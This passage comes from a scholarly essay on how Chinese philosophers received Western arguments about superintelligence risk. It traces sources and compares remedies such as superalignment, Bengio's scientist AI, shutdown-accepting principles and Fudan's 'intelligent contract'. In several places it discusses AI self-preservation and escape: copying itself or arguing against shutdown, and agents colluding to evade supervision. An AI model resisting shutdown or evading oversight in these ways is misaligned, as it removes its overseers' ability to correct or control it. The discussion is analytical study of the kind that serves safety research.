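| Thomas Kuhn, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* | English, 1996 | 1 | Comparison |
| Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | English, 2008 | 1 | Support |
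| Yorick Wilks, article on superintelligence | English, 2017 | 1 | Support |
| Tamar Sharon, *Human Nature in an Age of Biotechnology* | English, 2014 | 1 | Background |

Every Western work on AI in the list is in English. Han used the Oxford edition of *Superintelligence* although CITIC's translation had been out for four years, and he spells Bostrom's name 博斯特罗姆, while the CITIC edition uses 波斯特洛姆. He also cites Yudkowsky's chapter from the printed English book and gives no sign of having used the Chinese version on MIRI's website.

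Han does not cite Kurzweil in his notes. He mentions the singularity twice without a source, once as a more radical view than Tegmark's and once to deny that the changes he expects will come in an instant. He also cites no Chinese philosophers of AI, although Zhao Tingyang's first essay on AI had come out a year earlier. The only Chinese works in the notes are an edition of the *Book of Changes* and the survey of brain research.

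Han first cites Bostrom for the point that AI mostly does not copy the way people think. In the same passage, Bostrom adds that a machine's goals could differ just as radically from human ones, which leads towards the orthogonality thesis, but Han leaves this out. Han's second citation is for the "singleton", which he explains as a world with only one superintelligence. He counters it with the view of Wilks, a British AI researcher, that the idea amounts to science fiction. Bostrom defines a singleton more broadly, as any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government. Neither citation comes from chapters 7 or 8 of Bostrom's book, where he discusses a machine's goals and the likelihood of doom. Han does not discuss orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

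Han's article makes Yudkowsky's warning part of an argument that people will come to understand AI. Han credits him with the view that people can keep the initiative only if they fully understand the AI they build. For Yudkowsky this is a reason to worry, because he thinks people are much too quick to believe that they understand AI. Han mentions this condition just after predicting that people will find a reasonable way to live with AI as their knowledge grows.

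In an explanatory note, Han rejects the usual Chinese translation of "agent", 代理 ("proxy"), because it misses the agent's autonomy, and coins 人工自为者 (réngōng zìwéizhě) for an artificial agent. Chinese philosophers also use 自为 to translate the "for itself" of Hegel and Sartre. Han's agent sets its own goals, whereas Bostrom's only has to pursue one. Han classes everything else as weak AI, an assistant that follows human orders and stops when people want it to. The paperclip maximiser fits neither description, because it did not choose its goal and will not stop.

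### Can people keep up?

Han thinks that the pessimists compare a machine that keeps improving with a human being who does not. His argument has four steps.

1. Human nature has always changed, and people can now change it deliberately through gene editing, implants and perhaps direct links between brains and computers.
2. All progress in AI so far is the work of people, so it also shows that human abilities are growing.
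3. If human abilities stopped growing today, AI would stay at today's level and would threaten nobody.
4. People can therefore expect to adapt to stronger machines, provided they accept their own further evolution.

The third step fails if machines can improve themselves, as Good expected. Han attributes this possibility to Yampolskiy, but answers only that human evolution is just as unstoppable. This answer works only if people also improve quickly enough. If, to use invented figures, human ability doubled every 20 years and machine ability every two, then after 20 years people would be twice as able as now and machines 1,024 times as able.

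Han also complains that researchers overlook the possibility of raising human intelligence. This is unfair to Bostrom, because the chapter Han cites for the difference between human and machine thinking also examines genetic selection and brain–computer interfaces as routes to superintelligence.

Such an interface would be Han's best reply to the problem of speed, because a person connected to an AI could benefit whenever the AI improved. Han imagines that industry might one day make mental abilities to order and upgrade them regularly. But he warns that an interface with a back door or a harmful program would let someone control or poison a brain directly. A hostile superintelligence could use the same back door.

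Han also acknowledges that if people could store and exchange their memories, one body could have several identities, several bodies could share one, and the usual grounds for believing in free will would disappear. In 2017 Jiang Xiaoyuan had called a similar prospect a gentle form of extinction, but Han presents it as the next stage of human evolution. They disagree more about who would still count as human afterwards than about the technology.

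To show the harm in resisting change, Han imagines that the earliest modern humans had shared today's worries. They might have refused cooked food because it would enlarge some people's brains and increase inequality, houses because they would destroy the existing culture, and clothes because they would change ideas of beauty. If they had succeeded, nobody could have this discussion today. The example is a good argument against rejecting all change on principle, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a superintelligence, unlike cooked food, could make its own plans. The example also conflicts with Han's own statement that these early humans were anatomically identical to people today, since that would mean cooking did not enlarge their brains.

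Han replies more directly to the pessimists that artificial agents could not live as lone heroes and would have to cooperate to get what they need. He thinks most forecasts neglect this. But Bostrom's book has a chapter on worlds with many powerful agents, and machines that cooperate with one another need not cooperate with people. Han concedes a good deal on control, since he expects that an agent able to copy itself could also upgrade its programs and discard the moral rules people had installed. Zhao says much the same about a self-aware machine.

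Han's central remedy has Western precedents. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and Elon Musk said in 2017 that they would have to do so or become irrelevant. Han cites neither, so this is an uncited match. Tegmark may have been a closer source. His "Life 3.0" is life that can redesign both its hardware and its software, and a wholly artificial mind could qualify. Han instead treats it as the final stage of the upgraded human being, which makes this part changed reuse.

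### He Huaihong and Kurzweil's title

In about 2018, He Huaihong, another philosopher at Peking University, published an essay whose title reuses 奇点临近, the Chinese title of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The essay reportedly argues for restraint. A search found no copy, so the essay's sources and reasons for restraint remain unchecked.

The title is fairly good evidence that He Huaihong knew of Kurzweil's book. "The singularity is near" can be translated in other ways, and Science & Technology Review had used the similar title 奇点降临 in 2016. But the Chinese edition was well known by then, so he could have known the title without reading the book. The title also doesn't show whether he wanted to support Kurzweil's forecast, attack it or merely attract readers.

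He Huaihong's other known text on the subject is a chapter called "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age". The Berggruen Institute's 2020 press release *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists it among the contents of a Chinese collection. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers introduced the term "Axial Age" in 1949 for the centuries around 500 BC, when Confucius, the Buddha and the early Greek philosophers lived. Even a title that refers to ancient thought can therefore rely on a modern European idea.

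If the essay calls for restraint, He Huaihong and Han reached very different conclusions in the same philosophy department at almost the same time. Without seeing He Huaihong's notes, nobody can establish whether they had read the same books. The one clue suggests that their reading differed somewhat, since He Huaihong took his title from Kurzweil, who is not among Han's references. But reading can hardly explain the whole difference, because Han used Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, who all warn of disaster, and remained hopeful.

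Their attitudes to tradition may matter more. Han writes early in his article that nobody can successfully use the traditions and ideas of the past to limit present and future human activity. He Huaihong, in his chapter title, recommends going back to the Axial Age to think about AI. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on comparing a whole article with a title.

### An American institute's questions

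The collection with He Huaihong's chapter, 《智慧与智能》 (*Intelligence and Wisdom*), came out with CITIC Press in March 2020. It grew out of a project of the Berggruen Institute, which the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded in Los Angeles. From late 2017 the Institute's China Center brought Chinese AI scientists and philosophers together for dialogues and workshops. According to the Berggruen Institute, it asked them about four subjects:

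- what human nature is and how it is changing, and how nature and machines should be understood;
- what ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between people and machines;
- which human values AI should have, if people are to build values into it or let it learn them;
- where research in Chinese philosophy should go next.

Superintelligence is not on this list, though the third subject is close to the alignment problem. The contents of Zhao (2027), the English edition of his book on AI, list Zhao's answers under the title "Response to the Berggruen Institute's Questions about Artificial Intelligence".

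The English volume of 2021 has an introduction and nine chapters, according to *New Book*, a post on Warp, Weft, and Way, a blog about Chinese philosophy. Eight of the nine have counterparts among the seventeen in the Chinese book, and Roger Ames's chapter on the cosmology of the *Book of Changes* is new. The omitted chapters include He Huaihong's, Daniel Bell's on Marxism and Confucianism, Liu Xiaoli's on human and machine consciousness, and those of the AI scientists Chen Xiaoping and Zeng Yi. Most of the remaining chapters are Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist, which makes the debate look somewhat more classical in English than in Chinese.

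### Why less panic?

Bing Song, the director of the China Center, edited the English volume. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she gave three reasons why existential risk from AI had caused much less panic in China than in the West.

Song's first reason is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place human beings above everything else. The *Book of Changes* treats heaven, earth and humanity as parts of one order, and Buddhists regard all sentient beings as equal. Daoists have always imagined immortals with greater powers than ordinary people, so a superintelligence might be just another kind of superior being. Some scholars have begun to think of AIs as companions. Yao Zhongqiu's chapter in the 2020 collection has the Chinese title 人工智能，吾与也 ("AI is my companion"), adapted from a line in which the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai called all things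 his companions.

The second reason is that Chinese tradition accepts change and uncertainty as normal. The third is that all three schools begin with self-cultivation. From this, Song concludes that people cannot make a morally sound AI unless they first examine and improve themselves. She developed these ideas further in a later lecture at the University of Tokyo, where she treated AI as one of the "things" (物, wù) that people share the world with.

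Song also mentions a much simpler explanation, that many Chinese philosophers are calm about superintelligence because they do not believe machines will surpass people. This explanation does not depend on Daoist ideas about immortals. Xu Yingjin and Yuan Wei belong to this group, and neither needed a Confucian or Daoist premise to dismiss the danger.

The classics are not always calming either. Song herself reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. She adds that respect for nature may sometimes require people to hold AI back. Zhao, a contributor to her volume, used the *Book of Changes* to argue for a ban on self-aware machines. *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, in an extract published by Big Think, observes that early members of the schools Song draws on often condemned machines.

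The best-known case is in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. A disciple of Confucius sees a gardener carrying water from a well in a jar and tells him about a machine that could water a hundred plots a day. The gardener knows about such machines but would be ashamed to use one, because he thinks clever devices give people scheming minds. He is uneasy with technology because he fears for his character, not his life.

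Another difficulty is that a lower opinion of human beings does not make a machine less dangerous. Bostrom's paperclip maker would take apart forests, animals and rivers along with people, so a Buddhist who cares about every sentient being has more to lose than someone who cares only about humans. Accepting change has limits too. Extinction would be an exception to the line Song quotes from Richard Wilhelm, the German translator of the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out."

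Han offers some support for Song's second reason. He writes that Christians were long used to uncertainty about the fate of individuals but not about the final fate of humanity, and that people shaped by that tradition find it hard to bear the loss of certainty. He published this before either of the Berggruen books. But neither he nor Song presents data on how afraid anyone is. Western philosophers also differ widely, and Floridi, Searle and Boden were no more alarmed than Xu.

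A survey could separate the two explanations by asking philosophers in China first how likely they think superintelligence is, and then how much they would fear it if it came. If those with classical training were less afraid even when they expected it to arrive, that would support Song's account. Her own sample cannot show this, since the Institute chose many of the participants for their knowledge of Chinese traditions. Noema, the magazine that published her article, also belongs to the Institute. Noema's *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future* singled out the worldview that is not centred on humans as a major difference between East and West, but this repeated Song's claim and did not confirm it.

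### Two chapters as evidence

In his chapter "The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity", Chenyang Li, a philosopher who taught in Singapore, argues that people will lose their claim to be special, not that they will die out. He says Copernicus, Darwin, Nietzsche and Freud each removed a reason for that claim, and he thinks AI will remove the last one, superior intelligence. Floridi gave a similar account in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), with Copernicus, Darwin, Freud and Turing, but the first steps go back to Freud himself and are too familiar to prove that Li borrowed from Floridi.

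Li then tests two Confucian accounts of what makes people unique. Mencius found it in a heart that cannot bear to see suffering, and Xunzi in the ability to form communities. Li replies that engineers can program a robot to stop when it detects suffering, and that military robots can already act as a group. He considers Daoists better prepared than most for the discovery that people are not special. He also quotes Kurzweil on merging with AI and concludes that people should celebrate the loss of their old nature, because they never had the essence they believed in.

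This calm about human status fits Song's description, but other parts of the chapter do not. Li quotes Xunzi, who calls human beings "the most precious things under Heaven" and notes that they make use of oxen and horses. That is hard to reconcile with Song's statement that none of the three schools gives people a supreme position. Li's own rules for AI also centre on humans, since he wants the primary goal of advanced machines to be benefiting humanity. Like Asimov's laws, which he discusses, this leaves open how to make a machine adopt such a goal and understand it correctly.

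Liu Fenghe's Buddhist chapter fits Song's account better. Liu holds that people reach true wisdom when they no longer define the self by human capacities and see a "self-nature" that neither begins nor ends. Someone who believed this would lose nothing essential if a machine surpassed people at everything. But the belief has no bearing on whether anyone could control the machine.

### A borrowed question and an original answer

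The ideas in these chapters are ancient, but the contributors did not have to find the problem in ancient books, because the project had set questions and Western warnings were already famous. The Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, a report on a workshop at Peking University, says that the scientists present based their remarks on repeated warnings from experts in philosophy, universities and industry. It adds that AI cannot threaten human existence for now. Another of the Institute's reports, *Confucian Commonsense Meets the AI Revolution*, covers a talk in which Ames set Confucian thought against the fears that Kurzweil's 2005 book had raised. In both cases the Chinese material answers a concern from elsewhere. A quotation from Mencius shows that an author looked there for an answer, but it is not evidence that the worry began in China.

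China had its own old worries about machines. *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, describes stories from the Warring States period (475–221 BC) about self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spy on enemies, which aroused fears of destruction beyond human control. A modern author could have started from these stories, but they are about the dangers of war and clever weapons rather than a mind greater than its makers. Neither Han nor Li draws a fear of superintelligence from them.

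The answers can still be original. Kant said that Hume had woken him from his dogmatic slumber, but Kant's theory of causation is his own. A Chinese philosopher may take a question from Bostrom, or from an American-funded institute, and give an answer that no Western author had given.

One way to judge whether a classical idea matters to an argument is to remove it and see whether the argument changes. Han quotes the *Book of Changes* to show that the Chinese word for the humanities, 人文, has always implied change. But his case for upgrading people rests on evolution and technology and would be just as strong without the quotation, which serves as decoration or at most encouragement.

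Li's use of Mencius passes the test. Mencius distinguished affection for one's family, care for people in general and a sparing, considerate use of things. Li proposes that some advanced machines could move from the third group to the second as they begin to make moral decisions, without becoming equal to humans. He contrasts this with Kantian ethics, under which they would be either full equals or excluded altogether. Western philosophers have also written about degrees of moral status, but Li takes the three grades and the reasons for them from Mencius, and without them he would have no middle position.

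His answer, however, addresses how people should treat machines rather than Bostrom's question of how people could survive them. Song's self-cultivation likewise concerns the character of AI's builders, but even a conscientious programmer can give a machine the wrong goal. Zhao's proposed world authority is an exception, because it is both rooted in Chinese political thought and meant to keep the dangerous machine from being built.

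## After ChatGPT: Yang Qingfeng and Zhang Xiaoyu

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese about half a year after the English edition, if the usual date is right. News of AI 2027 appeared in Chinese within a day of its release in April 2025. The forecast, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, describes month by month how machines could automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027.

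On 4 April the technology outlet 新智元 told its readers that the doomsday timetable had arrived. Its article appeared on WeChat and then on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions sampled from the first few days appear to be based on the English original, and many linked to it. Only one full Chinese translation turned up, credited to the AI model Gemini 2.5. It had 105 views, while a discussion of the forecast on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had more than 155,000.

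### Why translation dates stopped mattering

Anyone who borrows from a text must have had access to it, so proof of access multiplies the odds of borrowing by 1 divided by the share of non-borrowers who also had access. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 10 per cent of the Chinese authors who did not borrow from a certain English book in 2014 could have read it. Proof that an author had access then multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability of borrowing from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. If 99 per cent of non-borrowers could have read a similar text in 2025, proof of access multiplies the odds by only 1.01 and the probability stays at about 20 per cent.

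Private translation makes the date even less useful. An author can now paste an English paper into a chatbot and read it in Chinese a minute later, leaving no publisher, date or odd spelling of Bostrom's name to trace. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, told a panel in March 2024 that ChatGPT had killed "all kinds of translation software". The pseudonymous Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion for ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* and noted that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse any interview with Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell.

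Some Western ideas reach Chinese writers through conversation. All the main speakers on the panel had just met Western AI scientists at a safety conference in Beijing. Zhang Hongjiang repeated a claim that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety, which he said came from a closed-door meeting on AI. A reader who later finds the figure in a Chinese essay probably won't learn who introduced it.

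The early coverage was incomplete. 新智元 removed everything about China from its version of the timetable, although the race between America and China is a main reason both sides in the forecast neglect safety. By 6 April a Chinese video site had a subtitled 46-minute excerpt from a three-hour interview with two of the authors. The excerpt included the debate about an intelligence explosion but stopped before the section on misaligned goals. Someone who watched only this excerpt would have heard much more about the second Western premise than about the fifth.

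Mistakes still help trace an essay's sources. Several Chinese items gave the forecast's length as 76 pages instead of 71. One blogger wrote that DeepCent, the forecast's fictional Chinese AI company, was founded in 2026, but in the original it already exists by then. An essay that repeats either mistake probably relies on Chinese coverage, even if its notes list many English sources.

The sample consists mostly of journalists and bloggers, and it is small. Yang Qingfeng's work offers better evidence of how philosophers now read.

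### Yang Qingfeng's sources

Yang leads Fudan University's research on the ethics of superintelligence. On 26 April 2025, three weeks after AI 2027 was published, the Shanghai Forum hosted the release of *ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a report in which Yang (2025) called belief in superintelligence a minority view that was becoming harder to dismiss. *ASI* includes a short history of the subject, with one sentence each on Good, Hans Moravec and Bostrom, and says that even after Bostrom's book the issue stayed within science fiction and "poetic narratives".

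In this account, people who build AI brought about the change. The former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever said in December 2024 that a superintelligence able to reason would behave unpredictably. Altman predicted that superintelligence would speed up science, and in 2025 Bengio proposed a safer kind of machine. Fudan University's notice of Yang's 2026 book names the same three men. Yang thus takes superintelligence seriously mainly because leading engineers do, not because Bostrom's argument persuaded anyone.

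Yang's most prominent text on the subject, *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), appeared in the November issue of *Social Sciences in China*, a leading Chinese journal. Yang denies that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages of one smooth development, and compares the history of AI to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. The web edition leaves out the notes, so the next table lists what Yang names or quotes in the text itself.

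| Kind of source | In Yang's article | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Western talks, papers and interviews | Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever, Altman, Tobias Rees, Google DeepMind | Support, occasionally target |
| Earlier writers on superintelligence | Good, Bostrom | Support (Good), background (Bostrom) |
| European philosophy, much of it long available in Chinese | Heidegger, Foucault, Gilbert Simondon, Nietzsche, Kierkegaard | Framework |
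| Chinese authors | Zhao Tingyang, Wang Tian'en, Gong Huanan, Mei Hong | Framework and support |

Yang discusses a suggestion that Geoffrey Hinton made at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, three months before the date on the journal issue. Hinton suggested that people give a superintelligence maternal instincts because they could not control it. Yang could hardly have found the remark in a book by then, even one in English, but may have read about it in a Chinese news report. Even the missing notes might not show where Yang found it.

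Tobias Rees, who runs a studio for philosophy, art and technology, told the magazine Noema in February 2025 that AI breaks with the modern assumption of a clear line between people, who are living and open to change, and machines, which are closed and fixed. A Chinese translation of the interview also circulated, and it is again unclear which version Yang read. Either way, this is changed reuse, because Yang credits Rees with the thesis that AI causes a philosophical break but then argues that there are several breaks.

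Some of the sources Yang quotes without naming are recognisable. One quotation describes AI as a ladder whose steps include programmable computers, machine learning, deep learning and, at step six, instruction-tuned models. This is the "ladder of generality" from *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by the American computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Another quotation, about the field that opens up after setting aside the usual forms of continuity, comes from *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, which Michel Foucault wrote to show historians the value of looking for breaks. Foucault is a likely source of Yang's method, along with Rees.

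Yang mentions Bostrom only as one of the few people who have spoken up about superintelligence, and spells his name 鲍斯彻姆. This is the fifth Chinese spelling so far and differs from the one in CITIC's edition. A careful reader of that edition would be unlikely to write it, so Yang probably knew Bostrom's work in English or second-hand. Nine years earlier, Zhai and Peng had cited *Superintelligence* six times.

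### Three breaks in the ladder

For Yang, the technical break is AI's change from tool to agent. Yang's example is RT-2, a DeepMind model that controls a robot arm. Its training had not covered every object it might encounter, but it could work out which object in front of it would serve as an improvised hammer. Yang sees such emergent abilities as the beginning of subjectivity and a possible route to machine consciousness.

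The hammer example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because choosing a suitable object is means-ends reasoning, which needs no inner life. The break may also be less sudden than it looks. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities of language models seem to appear abruptly only because researchers score them all or nothing. When researchers give credit for partly correct answers, the same models often improve smoothly.

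Yang's use of another DeepMind source illustrates the difficulty. In 2023 DeepMind researchers published two scales for AI. One grades performance from "emerging" to "superhuman", and the other grades a system's role from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Yang's article reproduces the second scale but ends it with 大师 ("master"), which is closer to "virtuoso", a grade on the first. A later Fudan report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), separates the two scales correctly. Yang's error obscures a point that is awkward for him, which is that DeepMind's second scale already includes the change from tool to agent, so a graded scale can include a change of kind.

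The philosophical break is that a superintelligence would become a knower in its own right. People know things through perception, memory, induction and the testimony of others. In Yang's view, a machine stores information without remembering anything, and it first learns from human data. But once it learns from its own dealings with the world, perhaps with other species, it could acquire knowledge of things no human body has experienced. Unlike the argument from RT-2, this idea does not depend on consciousness.

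The ontological break concerns what AI does to human existence. Yang discusses it through Zhao's phrase "existential upgrade".

Yang also considers whether superintelligence would be one being or many. Bengio had warned that several AI agents might secretly cooperate to escape human supervision. Yang finds the prospect chilling but uses Bengio's safety warning mainly as evidence that a superintelligence could exist as a collective.

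None of this refutes Bostrom, whose intelligence explosion is itself a sharp break and whose argument does not need a smooth path to it. Yang's opponents are those who say, as Yuan Wei did, that AI will always be a tool. This disagreement matters in practice because safety methods that work on a tool might fail on an agent. Yudkowsky had already made much the same point in his chapter.

| Western premise | Yang's article | Verdict |
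|---|---|---|
| Accelerating progress | Machines "overtaking" people is a metaphor that assumes unlimited time and ignores a possible merger | Premise not reused |
| Intelligence explosion | After people's last invention, machines design themselves; Good named | Cited reuse |
| Orthogonality | A machine evolves in order to exist better, and humans are its highest end | No match; close to the opposite |
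| Instrumental convergence | A machine facing shutdown may freeze, copy itself or talk people out of it | Partial uncited match |
| Difficulty of control | A superintelligence cannot be controlled without maternal instincts, as Hinton suggested | Cited reuse |
| Possible extinction | Digital life that learns from the physical world could end humanity; Hinton named, and Yang adds a "reset" of civilisation | Changed reuse |

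The notes might supply the missing citation for the partial match, but they would not resolve the tension between the third and fourth rows. If humans are the machine's highest end, it is hard to see why it would copy itself to escape them.

### Who gets credit for the upgrade

Yang credits the phrase 存在的升级 ("existential upgrade") to Zhao. According to the article, Zhao reduced the problem of AI to an existential upgrade, and Wang Tian'en accepted the concept and made it central to his own theory. The 2026 Fudan report cites Wang's 2022 article. The documented line therefore runs from Zhao through Wang to Yang and includes no Western author.

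In the article, Yang borrows a phrase from Zhao and also credits Zhao with two views, that AI begins as a question about knowledge and becomes one about existence, and that limits on AI would in the end require political cooperation between countries. Together, these views supply more of the article's structure than Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky do.

But Yang's reuse of this Chinese source changes the phrase's meaning. For Zhao, the upgrade happens to the machine and threatens people. Yang says that Zhao and Wang stress the positive side of the upgrade, and suggests that people and machines could agree to secure an upgrade for each other.

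Yang considers the word "upgrade" too mild for superintelligence because it implies continuity, and replaces it with "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃). Yang bases this idea on the "leap of faith", which the paper attributes to Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*. In that book, Abraham is ready to sacrifice his son because he trusts God. Yang suggests that people can trust today's AI conditionally, but may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence as Abraham trusted God.

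This is the least convincing part of the article. A machine that only pretended to be benevolent would benefit from unconditional trust. Yang may only mean to describe how helpless people would be, but then "leap" is the wrong word, because Abraham could have refused.

### Three names and six remedies

Two months before the journal article, Yang published another on catastrophic risks. According to Yang, philosophers speak of an existential problem, social scientists of ontological risk and natural scientists of catastrophic risk.

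Actual usage doesn't follow this division neatly. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), two social scientists at Fudan, used a form of the supposedly philosophical term in *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential risks of artificial intelligence"). They meant the ordinary Western worry, since they traced most present risks to machines with the wrong goals and described human extinction as a possible outcome. Computer scientists such as Hinton also speak of existential risk. Yang's "ontological risk" may simply be the English translator's choice for one of the Chinese terms built on 存在.

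Yang then goes through four scientific remedies and two philosophical ones.

The first is Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", which the English abstract attributes to "Joshua". Chinese authors write Bengio's first name with the characters for the biblical Joshua, 约书亚, so the mistake suggests that someone translated the abstract from Chinese without checking Bengio's own papers, although Bit Wise made the same mistake in English. Bengio proposes building a system that explains and predicts but has no goals, and using it for research and as a check on more dangerous systems. Yang reports that many consider this too idealistic. A firm that wants to sell AI workers will indeed have little use for a system that doesn't act.

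Superalignment, the second remedy, was OpenAI's name for aligning systems more intelligent than their supervisors. Yang thinks it has a sound basis in existing alignment work but faces a paradox, because the weak would have to defeat the strong. This is a serious difficulty but not a contradiction. In a December 2023 experiment, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, including its mistakes. GPT-4 outperformed its teacher on language tasks, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5. It still did worse than it could have with correct answers. It also had no reason to deceive anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a machine with such a reason would behave.

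The third remedy is to feed large models synthetic data until they collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had shown in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Western researchers mostly treated this as a fault to avoid. The remedy would use it deliberately to slow AI down, but it is unclear who would do this. Developers check their data, and a laboratory willing to ruin its own model could more easily stop training it.

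The fourth, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a bigger one. It can produce a weaker copy, but the original still exists.

Yang dismisses one philosophical remedy, Zhao's self-destruct program or "Gödel bomb", as a thought experiment that Zhao has abandoned. Yang also thinks putting humans at the centre is not enough, and proposes "humans as ends" instead. The phrase comes from Kant, who held that one must never treat people merely as means. A superintelligence with "humans as ends" as its supreme principle would switch itself off when told to, without copying itself elsewhere or trying to change anyone's mind. Yang compares this to human self-sacrifice.

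This proposal has two problems. Yang does not explain how to make a machine adopt the principle, so the alignment problem remains. The principle also does not clearly imply obedience. For example, a machine that treats human lives as its highest end would have a good reason to argue if a tired operator ordered it to shut down when it was close to curing a disease.

Western researchers had already worked on machines that accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, the machine is unsure what people want, so it treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong. Yang's proposal reaches the same conclusion but otherwise has little in common with theirs, because Yang's machine is certain of its principle, while theirs complies because it is uncertain. Yang seems to have used Kant independently,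 or at least not to have copied Russell.

### Fudan's contract

In the November article, Yang suggested that people and superintelligent machines could enter an "intelligent contract". Yang reasoned that the two sides have no basic need to harm each other and that both develop better together. A report on the intelligent contract was launched at the Shanghai Forum in April 2026, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026), and another followed in June.

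The paper distinguishes two kinds of contract. People make a negative contract out of fear or need, and a party that becomes strong enough can abandon it. The intelligent contract is supposed to be positive and rest on mutual benefit. Software would monitor for friction between people and machines, suspend a conflict when it arises and leave the decision to people. The system would use a four-valued logic. In the standard version, a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so a contradiction between two instructions does not have to stop the machine from working.

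This procedure could work for ordinary AI systems. For a superintelligence, however, the paper's own objection to negative contracts also applies to its positive contract. A machine that no longer benefits from human company could abandon a positive contract as easily as a strong state leaves an alliance.

The June report also shows how closely Yang and colleagues follow English-language sources. They give the number of signatures on two open letters as of 5 February 2026, so somebody on the team had consulted both by that day. Few exposure dates in the Chinese literature are as exact. The note on the October 2025 statement on superintelligence links to the organisers' own Chinese page. International campaigns can now publish in Chinese themselves, and when they do, there is no gap between original and translation to measure.

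Direct access to Western sources has not prevented misreadings. The June report says that Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of superintelligence into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but Bengio and his colleagues apply these categories to general-purpose AI, including systems already in use.

### Zhang Xiaoyu's civilisation contract

The historian Zhang Xiaoyu gives a different reason for a machine to keep its side of a bargain. Under Zhang's "civilisation contract" (文明契约), a superintelligence would spare humanity because it might one day meet a stronger intelligence. Zhang says the name imitates the social contract, the theory that people accept a common authority in exchange for security.

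For the conclusion to follow, the reasoning needs five premises.

1. A superintelligence could destroy humanity, and people could not stop it.
2. It wants to survive, or needs to survive in order to reach its goal.
3. It cannot rule out that a stronger intelligence exists or will exist.
4. Its treatment of weaker beings affects how the stronger intelligence will treat it.
5. Sparing humanity costs less than this protection is worth.

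The first two come close to the Western case for catastrophe. The second is Bostrom's point about self-preservation, which he uses to argue that a machine would be dangerous and Zhang uses to argue that it would be merciful. The contract also doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to care about people, both of which Zhao and Yang rely on. Even a paperclip maximiser could accept the contract, since it can't make paperclips if it is destroyed. If the argument works, it counters Bostrom using his own assumptions, which few of the Chinese replies do.

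The fourth premise carries most of the weight. Let p be the probability of meeting a stronger intelligence, and let d be the amount by which sparing humanity raises the machine's chance of surviving that meeting. Let V be the value of everything the machine would lose by being destroyed, and c the cost of sparing people. A machine that calculates in this way should spare them if

p × d × V > c

The figures here are invented. If V is 1, p is 1 per cent and people take up only a millionth of what the machine could otherwise use, d has to exceed just 0.01 per cent. That is encouraging, because the machine might give up almost nothing by sparing people. But people could also build a rival machine. If leaving them alone carried a 0.1 per cent chance of losing everything, d would have to exceed 10 per cent. It is hard to say why d should be that high, because the stronger intelligence may never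 learn what happened on Earth, or may not care.

The machine could also use fewer resources to preserve humanity, without being kind. It might keep a few thousand people in a reserve, or just a record of human genes, to show any stronger visitor. Like the comfortable zoo, this would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

The comparison with the social contract raises another difficulty. Hobbes thought that people make peace because even the weakest can kill the strongest, perhaps in his sleep. A superintelligence would have no such reason to fear people. Hume considered this case in 1751, when he imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them. He thought people should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice in the strict sense, because neither side would need the rules. Zhang would have to answer that the stronger intelligence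 replaces the threat that people don't pose, and whether it does depends again on the fourth premise.

Mercy could also break down along a chain of ever stronger minds. The strongest has nobody to fear and no reason for mercy, so the next one down gains nothing by being merciful, and so on to the bottom. Uncertainty prevents this, because no machine can be sure that it is the strongest. But uncertainty can also be a reason to attack. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilisations that cannot judge each other's intentions hide, and destroy any other they discover. A superintelligence that fears an unknown superior might silence humanity simply because people keep sending radio signals into space.

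Others had reasoned like this about machines before Zhang. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity attributes a "Meta-Golden Rule" to I. J. Good, which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea, but said that most of his friends did not believe it and that its payoff was hard to explain. He could not find where Good had published it and thought he had heard of it in the 1960s. In 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published a short story in which a new superintelligence bargains in its imagination with an older one it has never met.

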